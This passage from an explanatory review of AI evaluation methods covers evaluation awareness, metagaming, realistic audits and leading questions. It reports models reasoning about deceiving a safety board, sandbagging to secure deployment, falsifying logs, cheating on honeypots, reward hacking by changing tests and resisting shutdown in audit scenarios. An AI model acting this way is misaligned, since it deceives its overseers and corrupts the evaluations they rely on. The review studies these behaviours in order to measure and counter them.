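where researchers fit the weights w and the constant c on transcripts whose source they know. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about whether the transcript is a test, but the model may not use that information. Steering checks this by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs, which gives h + αw, and watching whether behaviour changes. The result needs care as well, because the added direction may affect more than the model's view of whether it is in a test.

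The fourth method compares transcripts in pairs. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real transcript. At 50%, the judge can't tell them apart. If the judge ranks transcripts consistently, the win rate is one minus a score like Needham and colleagues', so a score of 0.95 corresponds to a win rate of 5%.

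Comparing transcripts in pairs helps because models are poor at judging single transcripts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated single transcripts from 0 to 10 for realism, it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. Making a model choose between two transcripts cancels out a general tendency to suspect a test.

The win rate still depends on which real transcripts the researchers use. Kissane and colleagues used one set of 25 sessions from Kissane's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These had lower stakes than a typical audit, so the judge could do well just by picking the more dramatic transcript. A second set of 30 therefore mixed coding sessions with real chats that contained harmful requests or came from people in unusual or vulnerable situations. They also tried hiding one audit among many real transcripts, but the judge could sometimes find it by length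 alone because most of the real chats were short.

### Metagaming

Whether a model believes it is in a test doesn't always have a clear answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a broader pattern they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its work is graded or overseen, beyond what the scenario itself says. They took the word from tabletop games, where metagaming means using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move.

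A model is metagaming if it follows a rule because a monitor might catch a violation, even if it hasn't decided whether it is in training, a test or ordinary use. Its reasoning may also be wrong. For example, it may correctly work out that a test concerns safety, then wrongly conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction.

In one test, the model answers a private survey that will determine what it may do in a later deployment. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which can block the model's upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. In one transcript, the model reasons that it could lie because the board couldn't check the copy, then considers that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions.

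Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced how this reasoning grew during part of the capability training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The share of responses on alignment tests that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in a scenario that tests whether the model falsifies a log, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

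Incentives may affect when the reasoning appears. The model answered questions after reading that it was being evaluated. In the ordinary version, a score above a threshold would block its deployment, so it could secure deployment by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the control, a score below the same threshold would block deployment, so honest effort helped the model get deployed. Several measures of evaluation awareness rose during training in the ordinary version, but none rose much in the control.

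The model's comments about tests became more common only in the version where thinking about the evaluation could change the best answer. If training had taught the model to comment on tests in general, the comments should have increased in both versions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that awareness measured on a test with no conflict of incentives will be the same on a test that has one.

A fall in written suspicion is also hard to interpret. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act honestly for its own sake, or it may have kept reasoning about the grader without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

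Alignment training didn't reduce metagaming everywhere. On a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the sandbagging test, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested can be hard to count, even when they write it down. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading it, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice. The model also wrote "Redwood", the name of a safety research organisation, more often than "OpenAI". A search for the words "test" and "evaluation" would miss much of this. Training a model to stop writing down its suspicions could make the problem worse by teaching it to avoid detection.

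According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that the company's models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that current ways of measuring this are imperfect. The Risk Report also considers models that underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because a person told them to or because a low score could make deployment more likely. These problems may become more common as models get stronger. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

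### A test on which models did worse than in real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and have to decide how to respond. All six models they tested succeeded less often in the evaluation than in comparable real situations. This is the opposite of what people usually worry about, which is that recognising a test raises a model's score, as it did for model B in the earlier arithmetic.

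The news site Infobae reports that the test was called "Respect warnings" and that the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test, depending on the model. Models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

Those last figures are far higher than the metagaming rates Schoen and Nitishinskaya found in real use. In their samples, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. The two studies used different models and definitions. Hsu and Arnesen also looked at moments when an agent had just seen something like a warning, which may be when it is most likely to suspect a test.

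Recognition alone is a poor explanation for the gap. A model near the middle of the reported ranges would recognise the test in 70% of attempts and suspect a test in 14% of real cases, and its success rate would be 24 percentage points lower in the test. Under the earlier formula, recognising a test would have to lower that rate by 24 / (0.70 − 0.14), or about 43 points. But when Hsu and Arnesen told agents that they were being evaluated, performance didn't change significantly.

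The models' guesses about the purpose of the test mattered much more. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1%. A plausible reason is that a warning in a file or a tool's output can look like an injected instruction, which an agent should ignore.

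These figures alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour, because clearer warnings in some scenarios may have helped models both to identify the purpose and to respond well. Hsu and Arnesen addressed this with an intervention, in which stating the correct purpose substantially raised performance and stating the wrong one substantially lowered it. The models that most often wrote down a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between test and use.

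The effect could produce a misleading improvement in a developer's scores. Suppose a new version of the model guesses the right purpose where the old one guessed prompt injection in 30% of all attempts, and success rates within each group stay the same. Its score would rise by 0.30 × (61.3 − 22.8), or about 12 points, even if it treated real warnings exactly as before. A developer could also produce this rise by rewording the test.

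The study does not show how much of the gap comes from wrong guesses. Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Developers also build safety tests to bring out known failures, so the test may contain harder decisions than ordinary work does, which would lower a model's scores even if it did not suspect it was being tested.

The test still gave useful information about which models were better. OpenAI said in a later post on measuring alignment that models that scored higher on the test also tended to do better in real use. An evaluator could therefore use the test to compare models while rejecting its estimate of how often any of them ignores a warning.

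### Beliefs about what the grader rewards

A small experiment on a newer model seems at first to contradict Hsu and Arnesen. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot, a task with a tempting and fairly obvious way to cheat, and added a line at the start of the prompt stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

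The two results may be compatible, because the added line told the model both that it was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. This strongly suggests that cheating would count against it. Hsu and Arnesen also found large changes when they told models the purpose. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one line in one environment, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier tests.

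Another comparison suggests that Fable 5.2 is better at recognising honeypots than at avoiding cheating in general. On peralice's own honeypot benchmark, it cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark task with flawed scoring. Some of its apparent honesty on the honeypots was also misleading. Transcripts that looked like grader mistakes turned out to show real cheating, because the model had claimed to use numbers slightly different from those in its code.

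A visible grader can also bring out bad behaviour. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. Many tasks in such environments are faulty or impossible, so a model can earn reward on them by cheating. The resulting model cheated on graded tasks. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when an ordinary user suggested it, but it did such things when the researchers said they would grade it and made a grader clearly visible in its environment.

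Telling a model about a grader had no significant effect in one experiment, reduced cheating in another and brought out harmful behaviour in a third. The models differ in many ways, but these results make sense if each model acts on what it has learned graders reward. An evaluator who records only whether the model suspected a test would miss its belief about what the grader rewards, which best predicts what it does next.

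### Making an adaptive audit look real

Anthropic tried to keep the models that Petri audits from becoming suspicious. Following earlier work by AISI, it distinguishes two sources of clues that a model is being tested. Some come from the environment, such as an implausible user, tool results that contradict one another or an obviously planted temptation. Others come from the task itself, for example when a model receives unusual authority and finds secret evidence of wrongdoing. An evaluator can usually remove the first kind, but removing the second may remove the situation that the audit was meant to test.

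AISI's audits show why the second kind is hard to avoid. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also tested whether the models could distinguish these scenarios from deployment. Sabotage matters most in settings like this one, which also resemble a safety test more than most office work does.

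Petri 2.0 addressed the environmental clues in two ways. A second model, the realism classifier, checked each of the auditor's actions before the target saw it and required a rewrite if the action seemed implausible. Anthropic's researchers also edited the seed instructions, adding specific names and places, cutting language that implied nobody was watching, and moving opportunities to misbehave to later, less conspicuous points in the conversation.

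On Claude models, the edited seeds alone reduced mentions of testing by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. The combined effect is close to the 51% that two independent reductions would produce, so the two methods seem to remove mostly different clues. These reductions are relative, so a model that mentioned testing in 40% of audits would still do so in about 21% with both methods applied.

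Anthropic chose its edits partly by how often target models mentioned a test, so that measure may have improved more than the realism did. It expects that the models also became less likely to recognise a test without saying so, but it has no firm estimate of how much.

Kissane and colleagues instead gave Petri's auditor files from actual use, including system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index for finding suitable ones. In each of five scenarios, a user asks the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which is impossible to pass. The researchers looked for reward hacking, which here means making the tests pass by changing them or otherwise getting around them. They ran each scenario ten times under each condition, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both auditor and target.

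The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% with the standard auditor to 32.8% with the real material. The judge was still right about two-thirds of the time, down from about 95%. Its written reasons cited an audit looking "too clean" much less often, and odd users and artificial pressure less often. They cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

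Real material helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In one audit, the target learns that someone is about to shut it down and replace it, and that it can prevent this. With the real files, the win rate against the mixed set of transcripts stayed near 0%. Rewriting the seed to make the story more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the files to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

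Real conversations can have the same problem. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful chats as tests and the coding sessions as real use. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. It may therefore be impossible to disguise a harmful or dramatic audit from some models, because they would classify the same events as a test even in real use. The invoice test has an advantage here because bookkeepers ask for totals every day.

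The approach also failed for ordinary chats, at least in the form Kissane and colleagues tried. For five audits of sycophancy, they gave the auditor many real messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations and told it to use them as inspiration. The judge saw only the first message of each conversation, so nothing later could reveal the audit. The auditor's messages still didn't become much more convincing.

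### Whether adapting hides the test

None of these experiments tested a target on the same scenario with both a fixed script and an auditor that could react, so they don't directly measure the effect of adapting. Comparisons between tools and conditions suggest that adapting can make a test either easier or harder to recognise.

In a fixed script, the second message often doesn't fit the target's first reply. This is a clue that the conversation is a test, because real users usually read a reply before answering it. An adaptive auditor can avoid this clue and can also respond to any suspicion the target shows. Kissane and colleagues told Petri's auditor to roll back whenever the target said that it might be in a test, rewrite the message more realistically and try again. Across about 111 seeds, this reduced how often the final branch contained such remarks, though the researchers later abandoned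 the approach.

This method risks selecting for branches in which the target recognises the test without saying so. Suppose a target recognises the test in 60 of 100 branches and mentions it in 30 of those. If the auditor discards every branch with a remark, the rate of remarks falls from 30% to zero, but the target still recognises the test in 30 of the remaining 70 branches, or about 43%.

Long conversations also give an auditor more chances to slip. Each false tool result, for example, must agree with everything the auditor invented before it. If each turn independently has a 3% chance of containing a clue that reveals the test, the chance of at least one clue is 26% after 10 turns and 84% after 60, the maximum length in the coding audits. Turns in a real conversation aren't independent, and a model may need several weak clues before it becomes suspicious. But the calculation shows why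 an audit can need much better material than a single question does.

Some of the most realistic tests are static. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes a test in which a new model continues real conversations. For ordinary chats, this test is static because everything the model reads is fixed before the test begins. The new model's rate of evaluation awareness was similar to its rate in production, unlike its rate on traditional evaluations.

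Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools, because the new model may open files or run commands that the original model didn't. OpenAI then has another model simulate the result from the recorded session and a copy of the code. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these simulated results can show the model that it is being tested, just as they can in an audit. An evaluator replaying a chat also can't follow up on an error that the new model has just made. Evaluators may have to give up some realism to be able to follow up, or the reverse.

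### Whether less suspicion means more misbehaviour

If models hide bad behaviour during tests, they should show more of it when they are less suspicious of being tested. Consistent with this, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also cite earlier evidence that o3's remarks about alignment tests causally affected how often it misbehaved.

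In Petri 2.0, most of the ten targets misbehaved at broadly similar rates with and without the realism measures, although they mentioned testing much less with the measures in place. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read those transcripts and found a likely reason: the opportunities to act, such as an incriminating file, had become so inconspicuous that some models missed or ignored them. A target that doesn't notice an opportunity can't show how it would respond, so these results may hide an increase in misbehaviour among the targets that did notice.

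Kissane and colleagues didn't find a significant change in reward hacking in their coding audits either. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the target, the rate rose slightly in the more realistic audits, but with wide margins of error. These experiments were also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 50 audits per condition, the 95% margin of error on a difference is about 20 percentage points when the hacking rate is near 50%, and about 12 when it is near 10%. The true margins are probably wider because the audits shared only five scenarios.

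The auditor's seed instructions could also have hidden a difference. If the target responded well by asking about the impossible test, the auditor was supposed to try other wordings of the request and stop once one led to hacking. The final hacking rate therefore depends partly on the auditor's persistence. A target that was more cautious in the less realistic audits might still have hacked after a few more attempts by the auditor.

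Partly reducing a model's awareness of being tested would also change its behaviour only slightly. Suppose recognising a test lowers a model's rate of misbehaviour by 20 points, and better test material reduces recognition from 40% to 21%. Misbehaviour would then rise by only 0.19 × 20, or about 4 points. Kissane and colleagues raise the possibility that a model changes its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure whether it is in a test or in real use. If so, making audits somewhat more realistic might have no effect until they became almost impossible to recognise.

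Hobbhahn's results are more direct evidence that awareness can suppress misbehaviour because they come from changing the awareness itself, whereas a more realistic audit changes the files, the user and the visibility of the temptation all at once. But the results apply to particular models and tests, and Hsu and Arnesen's intervention shows that the direction of the effect can differ. A model that mistook a warning for an attack would behave better if it became less suspicious. Until evaluators also record what each target thinks the test is for, an unchanged average could hide improvements in some attempts and declines in others.

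## How follow-up questions change the answers

An auditor's questions can lead a target to give a particular answer even if the target never suspects a test. Suppose an auditor asks about line 23 of the invoice three times, and the target finally says it made a mistake there. The auditor may have uncovered an error or talked the target into admitting one it never made.

Follow-up questions can change a model's answer through at least four effects. The model may stay consistent with something it said earlier, yield because the question implies disagreement, take up a role or story that the questions suggest, or behave differently because the conversation has become long.

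### Carry-over from earlier answers

Suppose the auditor asks a model whether it checks its arithmetic, and the answer is "Yes, always." The auditor then asks whether it checked line 23, and the answer is yes again, although the transcript contains no check. If the auditor had asked about line 23 first, the answer might have been no.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how a model's own answer affects its next one. The experiment covered 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and 120 topics, such as activities, foods and animals. Each topic had six yes/no questions, including "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question and measured the probability of a yes to another. The two conversations differed in a single word. For each of the 3,600 ordered pairs, the coupling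 is

κ = L(yes, after a first yes) − L(yes, after a first no), where L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If a model answers yes to the second question 60% of the time after answering yes to the first and 50% of the time after answering no, κ is ln(1.5) − ln(1), or 0.41. A positive κ means that giving an answer to the first question makes the model more likely to give the same answer to the second, and a negative κ means less likely.

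In 21 of the 22 models, the first answer changed the probability of a yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the very small Qwen3 0.6B, the average change was 71 points.

More surprisingly, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling in 15 of the 19 models with chat training, and only 19% did in Llama 3.1 8B. The three models without chat training mostly pulled answers together. Some pushing apart is reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But the meaning of the questions can't explain all of it, because in one version of Qwen3 4B, replacing a system prompt about answering a survey with one about being a helpful assistant raised the share of positive pairs from 12% to 81%.

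Armstrong also looked for the cause in the networks' activations, which differ after "Yes" and "No" along a direction that is similar across topics. Removing this direction over a range of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction from the chat-trained models left at least 75%. The models therefore seem to retain a general trace of having said yes or no, and the next question determines which answer that trace favors. Removing the direction is an imperfect remedy because it also changed some models' answers to questions asked alone. An evaluator can avoid the effect more simply by starting a new conversation.

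The experiment inserted one-word answers into a simulated survey, so the effects may differ in size in a long audit of a frontier model. It does show that an auditor can't assume a model's earlier answers will make its later ones more consistent with them.

Models tend to repeat themselves when the auditor asks the same question again. Huang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, as part of a study of eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They took moral verdicts that a model reached in only a minority of its samples, placed them in the conversation as its answer, and asked again without pushback. If a model answering afresh would reverse such a verdict 80% of the time, their average figures imply that having the bare verdict in the conversation would cut this to about 42%, and having the verdict with reasons to about 30%. An auditor who gets the same unusual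 answer twice in one conversation therefore learns less than they would from asking in two separate conversations.

Carry-over may also explain a result described earlier, in which models' answers about sycophancy matched their behaviour within one conversation but not across two.

### Yielding to a challenge

Suppose a model correctly totals an invoice at $4,310, and the user writes, "Hmm, that seems high." The model replies, "You're right, I'm sorry. The total is $4,130." The user gives no reason for the doubt and suggests no other figure, but the model treats the remark as evidence of an error.

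Researchers have studied such challenges for several years. *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts early experiments in which asking "Are you sure?" led models to change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Other studies found that ChatGPT often couldn't defend a correct answer against invalid arguments. In the FlipFlop experiment, one of the early studies, Laban and colleagues (2023) tried five challenges on ten models.

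More recent results on small models are no better. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 42% and 43% of challenges. When their first answer was wrong, the same challenges led them to correct it only 12.5% and 14% of the time. If such a model starts with 80% of its answers correct, challenging every answer would leave at most about 49% correct, so the final answer in an interview can easily be worse than the first.

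*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that, in all three models tested, wrong opinions repeated over several rounds changed more MMLU answers than a single wrong opinion did. Challenges that stated no opinion changed 38.6% of the usable answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.8% from Gemma 2 9B.

Huang and Zhang examined this difference in frontier models. In each test, they replayed a question, the model's answer and one line from the user, then asked the model for its answer again. The control was the same transcript without the user's line, and they measured the line's effect as the difference in how often the answer changed. The control matters because models sometimes change their answers without any pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on longer arithmetic problems.

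The table shows the effects on 240 short moral stories, in percentage points.

| Model | User states the opposite view, fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer without stating a view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback had an average correlation of −0.01. An evaluator who asks only "Are you sure?" could rate GPT-5 mini as firm and Sonnet 4.6 as weak, while one who states an opinion would rate them the other way around. When models had to answer yes or no instead of replying freely, the two rankings were more alike, but pushback also made models more likely to say "no" however the question was worded.

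A user's stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own answers were already split than on stories where it always gave the same verdict. But even a consistent verdict could still change. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 of its initial samples, then called it wrong after a user stated the opposite view. Claude Opus 5's verdicts hardly changed on any of the stories.

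Moral stories have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a changed answer was an improvement. After a user stated the opposite answer, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers about 51 percentage points more often than correct ones. It often redid the calculation. Under most challenges, 70% to 91% of its replies showed working, compared with 15% when nobody challenged it. Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers about 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and mostly showed no working.

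*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model drops a correct answer even though the user added no information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. A single rate of changed answers would count both as yielding. Sonnet 4.6's corrections, the best outcome an auditor can get from a follow-up, fit neither definition exactly, because the user supplied no evidence and the model found the error itself.

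### Taking up a role

Suppose an interviewer asks a model, "What was hardest about your early years?" The model replies, "My training was strict, and I learned to fear mistakes." The interviewer says, "That sounds painful. Do you still carry that fear?" and the model says it does. The first question assumed the model had something like a childhood, and the follow-up assumed its training had hurt it.

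*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. The researchers played the therapist, asked questions written for human clients, and assured the models that they would be "safe, supported and heard". The models produced detailed life stories. Gemini compared training on human ratings to strict parents and safety testing to gaslighting, though no prompt had suggested either comparison. Claude repeatedly declined to be a client.

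The researchers then gave the models a set of psychological questionnaires, either one item at a time or all at once. The scores below are for the GAD-7, the anxiety questionnaire that O'Malley also used. Scores range from 0 to 21, and people who score 10 or more are in the moderate or severe range.

| Model and mode | One item at a time | Whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
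| ChatGPT, Standard Thinking | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

ChatGPT's scores fell when it received the whole questionnaire, as O'Malley found for other OpenAI models. Khadangi and colleagues link this to ChatGPT and Grok recognising the complete questionnaires. But Gemini often recognised them too and still reported high anxiety, so recognising a questionnaire doesn't always lead to favourable answers. Each setting has only one score, so chance may explain some of the differences.

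A later experiment by the same group gives much firmer evidence. It varied only the interviewer's manner, using the same interview questions and questionnaire in every session, and ran 25 sessions for each version. The average anxiety score was 13.1 with a warm therapist and 14.0 with one who reflected and reframed each answer, as in cognitive therapy. It was 0.04 with a neutral interviewer and zero with one who declined to engage emotionally. The models identified the questionnaire as the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, so recognition can't explain the difference.

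Khadangi and colleagues nevertheless argue that the interviews revealed a stable "alignment conflict schema", a recurring set of themes about training, evaluation, constraint and worth. They do not claim that the models suffer. In one experiment, they asked every question in a fresh conversation, which removed any story the model had built up. The first answers contained an average of 2.33 themes with or without this reset, and whole sessions kept 96% of their theme score. The themes also appeared when the interview became a performance review. But accumulated history did have an effect, since the number of themes per answer rose during ordinary sessions and fell across the fresh conversations.

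This shows that the models didn't need a long conversation to start talking about training and constraint. It is weaker evidence of a conflict, because the questions in the fresh conversations were still about the models themselves, and a language model has little history to discuss other than its training. The question that drew out the most themes, "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?", already mentions evaluation. Almost any model that can describe how developers build chatbots would produce some of these themes.

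The distress depended heavily on the interviewer. When the researchers told the models to refer to themselves as "the model" and avoid emotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, while 60% still explicitly mentioned training. The interview seems to have drawn out facts the models already had and to have supplied much of the emotional meaning itself.

The neutral score of zero isn't necessarily the true one. The neutral interviewer's manner may suppress emotional language just as the warm therapist's encourages it, and the experiment doesn't establish what a correct anxiety score for a model would be. The results do show that these models tend to describe themselves as distressed when a user treats them as distressed clients. This is useful information for a company that offers a chatbot for emotional support, even if the scores reveal nothing about the chatbot's state when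 nobody is asking about it.

### Drift in long conversations

A long conversation can change a model's behaviour even if no single question is leading. Suppose a model says in its first message that it has no wishes about its own future. The auditor then discusses consciousness and memory with it for 40 messages, never suggesting an answer. When the auditor asks again, the model says it would like to be remembered.

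Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a model's gradual move away from the character its developer intended. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Drift seems to depend on a conversation's topic as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character. The researchers ran 100 conversations on each of four topics with Qwen3 32B, with GPT-5 playing the user. Qwen stayed close to the assistant character in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. An audit in which the model totals invoices for an hour may therefore cause less drift than a shorter interview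 about its inner life.

### Interviews about welfare

Some developers interview their models about the models' circumstances, in case the models have interests that matter morally. These interviews are especially vulnerable to leading questions because the auditor usually can't check the answers against a record.

A model's answers can change with wording alone. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which responses to a welfare scale changed when researchers rephrased the items without altering their meaning. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found similar instability and concludes that claims such as "our AI reports being content" warrant skepticism. A prompt can also supply the answer. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a model that had just read that it has no inner life denied being conscious in 92% of cases.

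In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an attempt to measure the effect of leading questions. Automated interviewers questioned the model on 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory. They held about 50 interviews on each aspect and varied their style, persona and follow-ups. At the end of each interview, the model rated its feelings about that aspect on a seven-point scale. Of these ratings, 43% were mildly negative, 21% were neutral and 34% were mildly positive.

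Anthropic then ran one set of interviews that led the model in a positive direction and another in a negative direction, and compared the average ratings. If the averages were 4.6 and 3.8, for example, the interviewer's slant would account for the 0.8-point difference. Mythos Preview was somewhat swayed, but typically kept its main position and objected when an interviewer seemed too biased. Newer models were less susceptible than older ones. An outside assessment by Eleos, summarised in *Eleos AI Research*, also found Mythos Preview much less suggestible on these topics than Claude Opus 4.

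Anthropic also rewrote 90 questions to have a positive slant and measured activations associated with emotions just before the model replied. The sadness measure fell from 0.014 to 0.007, a small change compared with the 0.043 that messages from distressed users produced. This suggests the positive wording didn't greatly change how the model began its response, though the measurements don't show that the model felt anything.

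A model could resist leading questions because it has a settled view or because training taught it a fixed reply, and a memorised reply would be the most resistant. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a critical essay on LessWrong, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers welfare questions as if it had been trained on how to answer them. Mythos Preview said in 83% of its interviews that its self-reports might be unreliable because they come from training, and Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 5 lists the integrity of its self-reports as the concern that model expressed most often. These statements may also be products of training. Leading interviews can therefore expose unstable answers, but an answer that stays the same may still be inaccurate.

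### What interviews with people suggest

Survey researchers have long argued over whether interviewers should read out questions exactly as written or discuss with respondents what the questions mean. *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (Schober and Conrad, 1997) compared the two approaches using fictional situations with known correct answers. Discussing the questions improved accuracy when they fitted people's situations badly. Someone who works from home and looks after children between calls, for instance, may not know what to count as hours worked.

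Many questionnaire items also fit language models badly, like the one about checking one's car before a long trip. An auditor might get a more useful answer by explaining what an item is supposed to mean for a model. But the benefit for people came from clarifying the question, not challenging the answer, and it depended on respondents using the explanation to report facts they already knew. With a model, the explanation might instead act as a hint about which answer the auditor wants.

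Research on job interviews generally favours structured formats, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on the same scale. This supports using a fixed format to compare models. It is less relevant to an auditor searching one model for any serious failure, because recruiters rarely need to find the one question in 10,000 that would lead a candidate to behave dangerously.

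*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) compares adaptive and fixed follow-ups more directly. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten open questions and then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants also chose what they would do in 25 moral and social dilemmas. GPT-5 then tried to predict these choices from the transcripts.

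For 26 of the participants, the researchers could replace the adaptive follow-ups with four fixed ones that everyone had answered. GPT-5's accuracy was 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones (95% interval for the difference, −0.028 to 0.042). Neither kind of follow-up made the interview useful for predicting answers. Across all 46 participants, GPT-5's accuracy was 0.400 with the full interview and 0.392 with no information about the person, while always predicting the most common answer would have scored 0.407.

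GPT-5's errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas were mostly due to missing information in the interviews. Another model examined the errors and found that in 85% of them, the transcript contained nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. People had talked about their values and fears in general terms, which rarely showed what they would choose in a specific dilemma. Adding the adaptive follow-ups did help GPT-5 guess participants' self-reported personality types, raising its success rate from 0.326 to 0.543.

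This study can't show that adaptive evaluation of models is useless, because its participants were people, the value judgements being predicted had no right answer, and the sample was too small to rule out a small advantage. The participants also answered the fixed follow-ups after the dilemmas, which may have affected what they wrote. But the study does give evaluators good reason not to assume that a follow-up is informative just because it quotes the respondent and sounds perceptive. The follow-ups on the invoice are more likely to be informative because they concern the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

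### Controls that separate revealing from inducing

An evaluator can test for induced answers by asking the same final question in different contexts. Suppose an auditor's follow-ups suggest that a model hides its mistakes, and the model then answers yes to "Do you ever hide mistakes from users?" in 60% of interviews. The evaluator repeats the interviews with neutral follow-ups, then with follow-ups that suggest the opposite, and asks the final question in a new conversation. The table shows invented results for two models, with 100 runs in each condition.

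| What came before the final question | Model D says yes | Model E says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups suggesting that it hides mistakes | 60% | 60% |
| Neutral follow-ups | 22% | 57% |
| Follow-ups suggesting that it doesn't | 5% | 55% |
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |

The 95% margin of error on a difference between two of these rates is at most about 14 points. Model D's answer follows the auditor's suggestions, and the neutral interview hardly changes it, so those suggestions induced most of the 60%. Model E gives nearly the same answer whichever answer the auditor suggests, but a very different one without the interview. Leading questions can't explain that difference, but the interview may have brought up relevant mistakes, led the model to adopt a confessional role or lasted long enough to cause drift. An equally long conversation about something else would test for drift.

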